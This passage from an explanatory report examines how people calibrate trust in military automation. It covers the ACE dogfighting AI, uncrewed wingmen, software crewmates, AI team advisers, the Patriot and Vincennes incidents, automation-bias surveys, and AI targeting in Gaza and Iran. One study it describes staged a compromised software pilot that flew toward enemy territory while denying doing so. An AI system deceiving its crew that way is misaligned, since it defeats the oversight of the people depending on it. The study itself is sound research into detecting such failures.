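| Watching while the software flies dangerously | 18 of 20 seconds | 6 of 20 seconds |
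| Watching while the software flies safely | 12 of 80 seconds | 24 of 80 seconds |
| Total time watching | 30 of 100 seconds | 30 of 100 seconds |

Pilot A watches the software when she needs to and does her other work the rest of the time. Pilot B watches it 30 percent of the time regardless of what it is doing, so he will probably miss the moment when he should take over.

ACE researchers knew that they needed to measure what the dogfighting software could do as well as how much pilots trusted it. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that SoarTech, which led the first phase of this research, modelled trust from pilots' bodily signals and the way they used the system. The next step was to compare that trust with the software's abilities. In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues then measured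 signs of trust in real time during live flight, but left it to future work to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust.

The fight can also affect where a pilot looks. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) aimed to identify which phases of air combat raise or lower a pilot's workload while software is flying, and how the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions affect it. A pilot may look up because another jet is 200 metres away, even if she trusts the software, so researchers have to compare her gaze in similar phases of different fights.

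When a pilot takes back the controls, nobody finds out what the software would have done next. She may have prevented a crash or interrupted a safe manoeuvre that looked frightening. Researchers could find out by replaying the situation in a simulator, if the simulator is accurate enough.

The most recent experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), tried to improve pilots' attention as well as measure it. Pilots flew in real aircraft during combat manoeuvres, with software agents that only appeared to be in control. The pilots did combat-related tasks with and without a system for calibrating their attention. With the system, they did better at those tasks, reported a lower workload and trusted the software more.

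Better performance at a lower workload may not be a benefit here, because the tasks did not involve flying and a pilot can do them better simply by paying less attention to the aircraft. Paying less attention is an improvement only if the pilot was checking the software too often, and is otherwise dangerous. The rise in trust is ambiguous in the same way. A stronger test would have the software make mistakes at moments the pilots could not predict, and measure whether the system helped them notice.

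### The X-62A flights and the missing numbers

In September 2023, ACE tested its software in a dogfight between real jets. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* describes trials over a couple of weeks at Edwards Air Force Base in California. An AI agent flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA, against an F-16 flown by a human. A pilot sat in the X-62A in case anything went wrong.

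Officials reported that the agents "performed well in general", and DARPA said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. But officials withheld details such as how often the AI won, citing national security. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the tests. He has a point, because the result of a dogfight doesn't show how safely a pilot flew. Outsiders can't tell whether the pilots' trust matched the software's performance without knowing how often the safety pilots took over, how often they needed to, and how their trust changed between flights.

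The software was also changing, sometimes within a day, so a pilot's experience of it could quickly go out of date. By contrast, F-16 pilots had three years to get used to one system, and they could learn its faults because they stayed much the same for months.

In May 2024 the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in an AI-controlled F-16. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the F-16 reached more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet. The flight showed Kendall's confidence in the AI, but one successful flight, like the video of the student pilot, is weak evidence of reliability.

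Better evidence is hard to get, according to Javorsek's briefing, because the Air Force has few suitable test aircraft. He cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to cover 275 million miles to show that it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. Makers of self-driving cars, he says, have tested thousands of vehicles over hundreds of millions of miles with a person ready to take over. In 2022 the Air Force had one such test aircraft, the X-62A, and ACE was going to add two small jets.

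That estimate follows from a statistical rule. If nothing goes wrong in n hours or miles of testing, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For cars, 275 million miles without a death would show that the rate is below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers at the time of the estimate. For a combat aircraft, 1,000 hours without a dangerous mistake would show only that it probably makes fewer than three such mistakes per 1,000 hours. Each major software change would also make the hours flown before it weaker evidence of safety.

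Javorsek would use whole squadrons of crewed aircraft to test autonomy, and introduce simpler aids for pilots before full autonomy. He proposes measuring progress in hours per disengagement, the average time between pilot takeovers. The extra flying would help, but the measure depends on both the software's reliability and the pilot's trust. A pilot who trusts the software too much will take over less often, which makes the software look more reliable. Testers would need to review the flights and count the dangerous moments when the pilot did nothing, as well as the takeovers.

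### Supervising uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force wants pilots to direct uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). A pilot commanding several needs to decide how much to trust each one separately, because one may fail while the others work. In Shaw's experiment, students who had no information about accuracy trusted the other drones less when one was bad.

Joseph Lyons and his colleagues tested whether the same thing happens to fighter pilots. According to *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024), they put 13 experienced pilots, some of them retired, in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six scenarios with four CCAs, watching them for errors, reporting any odd behaviour and choosing one to strike a ground target. One CCA was unreliable in four of the scenarios, and all the CCAs worked perfectly in the other two.

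The unreliable aircraft did not significantly lower pilots' trust in the others. The researchers also gave some of the CCAs different names and suggested they had different capabilities, in case this helped pilots tell them apart, but it made no significant difference.

The pilots may have avoided the students' mistake because of their experience, or because they were looking for errors they could see. The second explanation is plausible because Shaw's students also told the drones apart once they had accuracy figures and feedback. Giving students and pilots the same task would separate the two explanations.

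The study was also small. With 13 people, a simple comparison of each pilot's ratings with and without the bad aircraft has an 80 percent chance of detecting a large effect, about 0.85 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. Lyons warned against relying on one study and called for others to repeat it.

Unreliable CCAs significantly increased pilots' workload, which is a drawback even when pilots correctly identify the one that is failing. Pilots who trusted an aircraft more also reported a lower workload. Trust may have saved them effort, or they may have trusted the aircraft that gave them less trouble. A lower workload is a warning sign if it comes from trusting an aircraft that is failing.

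Critics doubt that pilots in a real fight will have time to supervise at all. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical drone that rapidly gives its pilot a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft labelled as a threat. In the rush, the pilot may not notice the mistake. The simulator study can't resolve this doubt, because watching the CCAs for errors was part of the pilots' job. A harder test would have pilots fight an enemy at the same time and check whether they still noticed the CCAs' errors.

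Flight tests have begun to resemble that job. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes a trial by Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and the University of Iowa. A person in one jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled jets, which worked together to defeat two mock enemies with simulated weapons. The trial showed that the commands and the software could work together, but not whether the commander trusted the jets appropriately. The commander also had less information for judging the AI than a pilot in the X-62A, who can feel the aircraft turn and take the controls.

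Officials have so far offered more advice than data about trust in CCAs. In July 2026 Kendall, by then out of office, said that operators would have to "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Simulators let pilots practise with far more failures than would be safe in the air. But pilots who train with simulated CCAs learn how reliable the simulated ones are, and Javorsek warns testers to expect differences between simulation and reality. If the real aircraft fail more often, or in ways the simulator's designers didn't think of, pilots will arrive at their first exercise with too much trust in them.

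## Does it help to treat the machine as a teammate?

Treating a machine as a teammate helps when it leads designers to build and test the machine for work with people. There is much less evidence that telling operators the machine is their teammate helps. In the best-known experiment, crews with a software pilot did roughly as well as crews of human beginners, but clearly worse than crews with an expert. AI advisers that coached human teams have had mixed results.

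A tool does what its user tells it to. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) describes teaming as a partnership in which people and AI agents pursue shared goals, give each other feedback and adjust to each other's work. A navigation app that finds a new route after a missed turn is a tool. It would be more like a teammate if it knew the driver was trying to catch a ferry, asked whether she still hoped to make it, and held back minor alerts while she merged into traffic. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Konaev and colleagues' study, the US military wants intelligent machines to be trusted partners as well as tools.

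### A software pilot in a drone crew

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes research for the Navy in which a software pilot was one of three crew members flying a simulated drone. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about each target. The pilot agreed on a height and speed with the photographer, who took the picture and told the others whether it was good. Everyone communicated by text chat. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built the pilot to simulate human thinking, with about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

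Thirty crews flew five missions of up to 40 minutes each. Ten crews had the software pilot, ten had a beginner, and ten had a trained experimenter who asked for information and passed it on at the right moments. The scores below are out of 1,000.

| Average score | Software pilot | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole crew, per mission | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot alone | 608 | 765 | 854 |
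| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |

The scores of the software pilot's crews and the beginners' crews did not differ significantly, but this doesn't show that the two were equally good. The published statistics are compatible with anything from a 20-point advantage for the beginners' crews to a 110-point advantage for the software's. The expert's crews did significantly better than both and improved over the missions, while the software pilot's crews got worse.

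The software's weakness was teamwork. It had averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple programs as its crewmates, well above the beginners' 765, but it averaged only 608 with human crewmates. The comparison is complicated by four missions in which the software stopped responding and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. Good crews learn to offer information before anyone asks for it. Crews with the software pilot relied more on asking and gave fewer status updates than the other crews. The software could request what it needed, but it was poor at anticipating what the others would need.

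People also had to write to the software using templates, because it couldn't understand the full range of ordinary messages. Today's language models have largely removed that obstacle, but software that can understand messages won't necessarily send one when a busy photographer needs it.

Believing that a crewmate is a machine can change how people work. In an earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues, all the pilots were human, but the researchers told half the crews that theirs was software. Those crews gave the pilot more suggestions, liked it more and reported a lower workload in later missions. They were also less efficient at photographing targets. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) reports a similar result. A human expert secretly controlled the supposed AI, yet teams that included it did worse than all-human teams. The difference was not significant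 on easy tasks, but it grew as the task became harder. The label may have caused the gap, although an expert pretending to be a machine may also behave differently from an ordinary teammate.

### Trust in a machine crewmate

In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues used the same drone task to study trust over time. Each of 22 crews flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart, with an experimenter posing as the software pilot. The researchers staged faults in the displays and made the pilot misunderstand messages. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying going there. Crews overcame about 65 percent of the display faults and 64 percent of the pilot's failures, but only 41 percent of crews caught the attack.

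Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 out of 5 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. (The paper describes the direction of its scale inconsistently, but treats higher scores as more trust.) The crews had good reason to trust the pilot less, because they filled in the second questionnaire soon after it had headed for enemy territory and denied doing so. McNeese and colleagues present the fall as a problem to solve, but it would have been more worrying if trust had stayed the same.

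Crews that performed poorly trusted both the pilot and their human crewmates less than middling crews did. Failing at a task can lower people's trust in everyone involved, so this result doesn't show that low trust made the crews perform poorly.

People may also trust a team less because it includes a machine. In a search-and-rescue experiment reported in *When robots reshape teams*, mission commanders trusted the navigator significantly less when the team included a robot. The teams found an average of 4.2 victims with the robot and 4.7 without it, but this difference was not significant.

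### DARPA's AI advisers

In DARPA's ASIST programme, the AI coached a team of three people instead of serving as a member. The agents were supposed to observe the team, infer its members' goals and plans, and tailor their advice to them, according to Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024).

In *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023) describe the programme's rescue task, set in a collapsed building in the video game *Minecraft*. A medic could diagnose injuries, an engineer could see which structures might fall, and a searcher could detect heartbeats. Stabilising a critically injured victim required two people nearby. Each team played two 17-minute missions. *TRIBE* (2026), which analyses what the teams said to each other, lists eight groups: six with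 AI advisers from different research teams, one with a human adviser and one with no adviser.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* that even the human adviser did not significantly improve performance. The task may have left little room for any adviser to help, which would make it a weak test of AI advice. Carnegie Mellon University describes other experiments in which teams of four got live feedback on how well they were collaborating during an online rescue task. The feedback didn't improve their performance either.

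The 13 teams with Pynadath and colleagues' own adviser had the lowest mission scores. They had also scored lower on tests of gaming skill beforehand, and their adviser intervened least often and had no model of the rescue task. Still, when it pointed out that a player was ignoring teammates' requests, the problem became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. But the adviser sent its messages when a team was doing badly, and the team might have improved without them. Researchers could test this by randomly withholding half of the messages.

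Bendell and colleagues looked for patterns in 2,067 messages from the AI advisers, about nine per mission. Among the teams that worked with one of the advisers, those that got a larger share of messages about sharing information scored higher (a correlation of 0.54), and those that got a larger share of motivational messages scored lower (−0.56). The most common motivational message was "Keep going! Do your best teamwork", which would do little to help a medic find a victim. The two correlations are largely the same finding, because a larger share of one kind of message leaves less room for the other. The advisers may also have sent more encouragement to struggling teams.

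A later ASIST study collected data from 1,160 trials in which teams disposed of bombs. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) found that a team's performance did not significantly affect its members' ratings of their AI adviser. Teams with more of the skills and traits suited to the task and to teamwork gave higher ratings. This could indicate poor calibration if the ratings depended more on the people than on the advice. But a team can also fail despite good advice, so researchers would need to compare the ratings with the quality of the advice.

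Adam Fouse of Aptima, which worked on the programme, told Arizona State University that the AI's ability to provide the right information at the right time was "a bit limited". A narrower AI coach has since done better. *Socratic* (2025) describes a system that learns from recordings of pairs at work and steps in when two partners seem to be following different plans. In a randomised trial with 30 people in each group, coached pairs scored significantly higher than uncoached ones. The system was trained on data from the same tasks, and a military AI adviser often wouldn't have such data for a new kind of mission.

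### How many machines can one person supervise?

A person can supervise only as many machines as she can get back to in time. Robotics researchers use two quantities to estimate the limit. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working well again. While one machine works alone, she can attend to others, so the largest number she can keep busy, called the fan-out, is:

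Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an operator takes one minute to instruct a drone, which then searches usefully for four minutes. The fan-out is 4 ÷ 1 + 1 = 5. With five drones, each works usefully for four minutes out of five, so together they do the work of four drones searching without a break. Ten drones would also do the work of four, because the operator gets back to each one only every ten minutes. In that time, each drone searches usefully for four minutes and spends five waiting or flying on outdated instructions.

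The real limit is usually lower. If the operator needs 20 seconds to remember what a drone was doing, interaction time rises to 80 seconds and the fan-out falls to four. Two drones can also have emergencies at once, which can overwhelm an operator who copes well on average. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a simulation in which an operator with four vehicles was overloaded for most of the mission, even in a benign setting. Performance suffered most when the operator had to communicate.

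The operator has to judge the neglect time herself, so her trust affects how many machines she takes on. If she thinks she can leave the drones with a neglect time of four minutes alone for nine, she will accept ten of them. If she distrusts them enough to check each one after two minutes, she can manage only three.

Faster machines don't necessarily raise the limit. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *human machine teaming in battle management* reports an Air Force trial in which AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. But if a person still makes the final decision, the time she needs to check each plan counts as interaction time, and more plans per hour means more checking.

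In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that as machines become more autonomous, the human role should move from control to command. An officer would set the purpose and limits of a mission and let the machine work out how to achieve it, as she would with a trusted subordinate. This could allow one person to direct many more machines, but only if the machines can work acceptably for longer on their own, and giving an unreliable drone broader orders doesn't lengthen that time.

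### Teammates built on language models

Language models can take part in a team's conversation without templates. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 435 people in 122 teams to work without AI, with one shared ChatGPT connection, or with one for each member. AI improved the teams' performance.

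In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. In the same year, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral published *Collaborating with AI Agents*, an experiment in which people made advertisements with a human or an AI partner. Teams with an AI partner wrote better text, but all-human teams produced better images.

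That difference shows why resolution matters in a team. Someone who knew her AI partner's strengths would leave the writing to it and pay closer attention to the pictures herself. The images may have been worse because people failed to do this, or because a second human eye is useful. Like most experiments on office work, these measured the quality of the finished product, which doesn't show how often people accepted the AI's mistakes. The participants also didn't risk physical harm, which a drone crew might.

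### The dispute over the word

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the field for the Air Force in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The committee was led by Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness underlies the Army's transparency model. It found it useful to think of people and AI working together as a team, but concluded that people should remain in charge, for ethical and practical reasons. It also found large gaps in the evidence. Much of the research on trust had looked at one person with one machine, so the committee called for studies of larger teams and of how trust develops in them. It also called for better measures and models of team performance, and realistic settings in which to test them.

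Critics of the metaphor, such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, want designers to build powerful tools that people control instead. They argue that calling a machine a teammate encourages people to expect human judgement from it and makes it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Some experiments support their concern. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* found that people trusted human-like teammates more than machine-like ones. Among the human-like teammates, people blamed the higher-ranked ones more. But a human manner or a rank doesn't make a machine more reliable, and courts can't hold a machine responsible for its mistakes.

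Making a machine seem human may not even achieve what its designers want. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* reports that human-like AI influenced people's behaviour less across several experiments, including one in a simulated self-driving car.

Defenders of the metaphor reply that many jobs can't be divided into a human part and a machine part. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues based a design method, called coactive design, on this interdependence. Designers list what each party needs from the other at every step, and make sure that people can see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. The drone crew shows why this is useful, because the photographer couldn't take a good picture unless the pilot flew at the right height and speed, and the pilot couldn't choose those without knowing what the camera required. The software pilot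 looked better than a human beginner when it was tested without people, and its weakness showed only when it was tested in a human crew.

I think the defenders are right about how the machine should work, but I agree with the critics about how it should be presented. A drone doesn't need a name, a rank or a friendly voice to warn its photographer before it changes height. Designers who want to add those features should have to show that the features help operators tell when the drone is wrong.

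## What do combat incidents and targeting systems show about overtrust?

In combat, trained crews have sometimes acted on a machine's mistake, with fatal results. It is seldom clear that the operators' overtrust was the main cause, because faulty equipment, poor training and pressure to act quickly usually contributed too. The best-documented cases are from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Outsiders know much less about the AI systems that now help armed forces choose targets.

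### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them from the ground. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out threats and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's official summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether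 to fire.

The Tornado's failure to reply was weak evidence that it was an enemy. Its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that didn't trigger a cockpit warning. The battery could send an encrypted request, but it lacked the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The computer also used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a target as a missile, so a crew that treated it as separate confirmation would have been counting the same fact twice.

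After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. On 2 April a Patriot still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command, which ran the war, found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report raised confidence in the others, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

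John Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootings, gives a different account. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that electromagnetic interference made the system report a missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and its interceptor found the jet while searching for the missile.

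The two accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire. If Hawley is right, the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what the order would do in that mode. Either would be a different mistake from trusting the computer's classification too much, which the crews also did.

Agreement between the batteries was also less reassuring than it seemed. If two radars each report a false missile once in 1,000 checks, for unrelated reasons, both will report one on the same check only once in a million. But if the same interference can cause false reports in both, the second report adds very little evidence that the missile is real.

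### What the inquiries blamed

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" and given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

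The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, emphasised how rare real missiles had been. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, and operators' training to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

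The Army had reason to expect such mistakes. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had handled the system's human side, reports that earlier tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and operators' training didn't cover it. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army's air defenders came to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

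So the crews did overtrust the Patriot, but largely because the Army had taught them to. Hawley warns against blaming them too much. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who hadn't stopped the attack on the F/A-18. Hawley considered that recommendation hindsight, and Central Command disciplined nobody. In the Tornado case, Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

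*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces the problem further back, to a gap between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the Patriot's software. On this view, better training or culture would not have prevented the computer's malfunction.

The Army has since taught trainees to question the system's classifications and has increased oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer than before. When the Army tested improved software a few years after the shootings, he and his colleagues still saw far too many friendly-fire mistakes.

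### Aegis and the opposite mistake

The Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as the Patriot defends troops, and it can also fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the Army used the Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and Army training relied on "rote drills". The Navy favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors helped identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty.

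Under the same manual, however, sailors who were short of time and couldn't get the correct reply had to assume the aircraft was an enemy. A Navy crew that followed this rule could have shot down the Tornado too.

The Navy's approach had also failed before. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships, reported a descending military one. They would have done better to rely on the machine. Ding attributes this disaster, too, partly to software development choices, so the crew may not have been entirely to blame for failing to use correct information.

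Kahn and colleagues' comparison shows that two organisations can use similar machines very differently, so an operator's trust depends partly on what her service teaches her. These cases don't show which service had the safer culture, because a Patriot crew was two people in a van, sometimes with poor communications, while a cruiser had a large team and its own sources of information.

### Why incidents don't give an error rate

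In 2003, two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 sorties, that is about one in 20,000. Judging how prone the crews were to overtrust would require knowing what share of the system's mistakes they accepted, which neither figure shows. They accepted every mistake if the Patriot misclassified only those two friendly aircraft, but just one percent if it misclassified 200.

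A crew that correctly holds its fire may leave no public record. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in the 1991 war, but nobody can calculate a rate from them. The Defense Science Board's full report and the reports of the boards that investigated the shootings are classified. The Defense Science Board also found that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

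Sources disagree even about how much time the crew that fired on the Tornado had. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, while Hawley's 2007 review says less than ten seconds. With a minute, the crew might have radioed for help, but in under ten seconds even a very sceptical crew could have checked very little.

### A survey experiment in nine countries

An experiment can show how often people accept a machine's mistakes, which combat incidents cannot. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

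*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the task in detail and reports repeating it with military cadets. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly assigned whether its advice would be right.

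In the nine-country survey, reliance on AI rose and then levelled off as people's background in AI increased. People with the least background were slightly averse to AI advice, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and those with the most were better balanced. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI feel they understand it but don't yet recognise its limits. The survey provides less evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

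### What civilians can show about trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the military because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ on such a task. The follow-up gives reason to doubt this. It compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with the 702 original respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
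|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice (share of easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice (share of the same easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the closest to F and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and accuracy in practice. The adjustment matters because the civilians got 52 percent of answers right, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to take advice from an adviser she believes is well tested, even if the advice turns out to be wrong.

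The last row probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. According to the paper, the count includes only cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the total expected if every easier round with AI advice were counted, which is about 524 (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If all those rounds were counted, someone who was right the first time and kept her answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting its advice.

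Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with an adviser described as well tested and 4.6 percent with one described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. Like the Patriot crews, the cadets were responding to a reputation. That was sensible given what the cadets knew, but the researchers had chosen the right and wrong advice at random, so the "well-tested" advisers were no more accurate.

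The comparison can't show that military education made the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets also weren't an experienced crew, tired and under attack. A survey of civilians can suggest what makes people in general more likely to follow bad advice, such as a little knowledge of AI, but it can't predict how often a trained crew will follow it, because training can reduce overtrust or, as with the Patriot, increase it.

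### AI-generated targets in Gaza

Israel has used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to help choose targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the military relied on AI-generated target lists on a large scale and had shortened its usual checks. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes the dispute that followed over figures including a review time of 20 seconds per target, an error rate of 10 percent and a list of 37,000 targets.

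The Israeli military acknowledges that Lavender exists but describes it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The military says its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and has called the reported figures "baseless in fact".

Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, also think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence in a target that Israeli commanders required before a strike. If so, an officer who approved a doubtful target may have been applying her commanders' standard rather than trusting the machine too much.

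Even if a review time of 20 seconds were confirmed, it wouldn't show whether officers overtrusted Lavender. Twenty seconds might be enough for a final look at a file that analysts had checked for days, but not if it were the only human check. Investigators would also need to know what other evidence the officers had and how often they rejected a target.

### The campaign against Iran

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite Bloomberg's reporting that US Central Command used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Information reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

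In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The debate also concerns a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Maven's wide use in the campaign doesn't show that it proposed the school as a target, or that whoever approved the strike trusted it too much. If a database wrongly listed a school as a military building, for example, an officer working without AI could also approve a strike on it. To blame overtrust, an inquiry would have to establish what the system recommended and whether the people who approved the strike had information that contradicted it.

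### Overtrust or pressure to approve?

An officer may approve a wrong target because she trusts the machine too much, or because her commander has left her too little time to check the target. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes, so she can check 96 targets in an eight-hour shift. If her commander expects 480 decisions, she has an average of one minute for each and will have to approve or reject most of them without a proper check. Teaching her to be more sceptical won't give her more time.

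The efficiency that attracts armed forces to these systems can create this pressure. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nothing is lost if the software does everything the other people did, but if some of them were also catching mistakes, the remaining 20 have far more to check.

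Kahn and colleagues also distinguish an operator's bias from procedures that tell her to trust AI more than its accuracy justifies. They suggest studying the second problem with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could give officers the same mixture of right and wrong targets while varying the time allowed and whether a commander presses for quick approval. Officers who accept wrong targets even with plenty of time and no pressure are probably overtrusting the system. If they accept many more when the commander wants speed, the commander's demands are part of the problem.

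The article on The Cove proposes that, before a strike, a legal officer should ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Asking this question could help with both problems, because it makes someone look beyond the machine's recommendation and gives a doubtful officer a reason to stop. But it will work only if officers have time to find the answer and commanders accept it when the answer is no.

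## What does military doctrine say about trust, and does it fit the evidence?

American military doctrine requires that weapons let people exercise judgment over the use of force, but it sets no standard for how closely their trust must match a weapon's performance. Its rule that operators must learn a weapon's limitations fits the evidence well. The evidence that transparency improves judgment is mixed, and a person who can stop a weapon may not notice in time that she should. The Pentagon was due to revise its main directive on autonomous weapons by early September 2026, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

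### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

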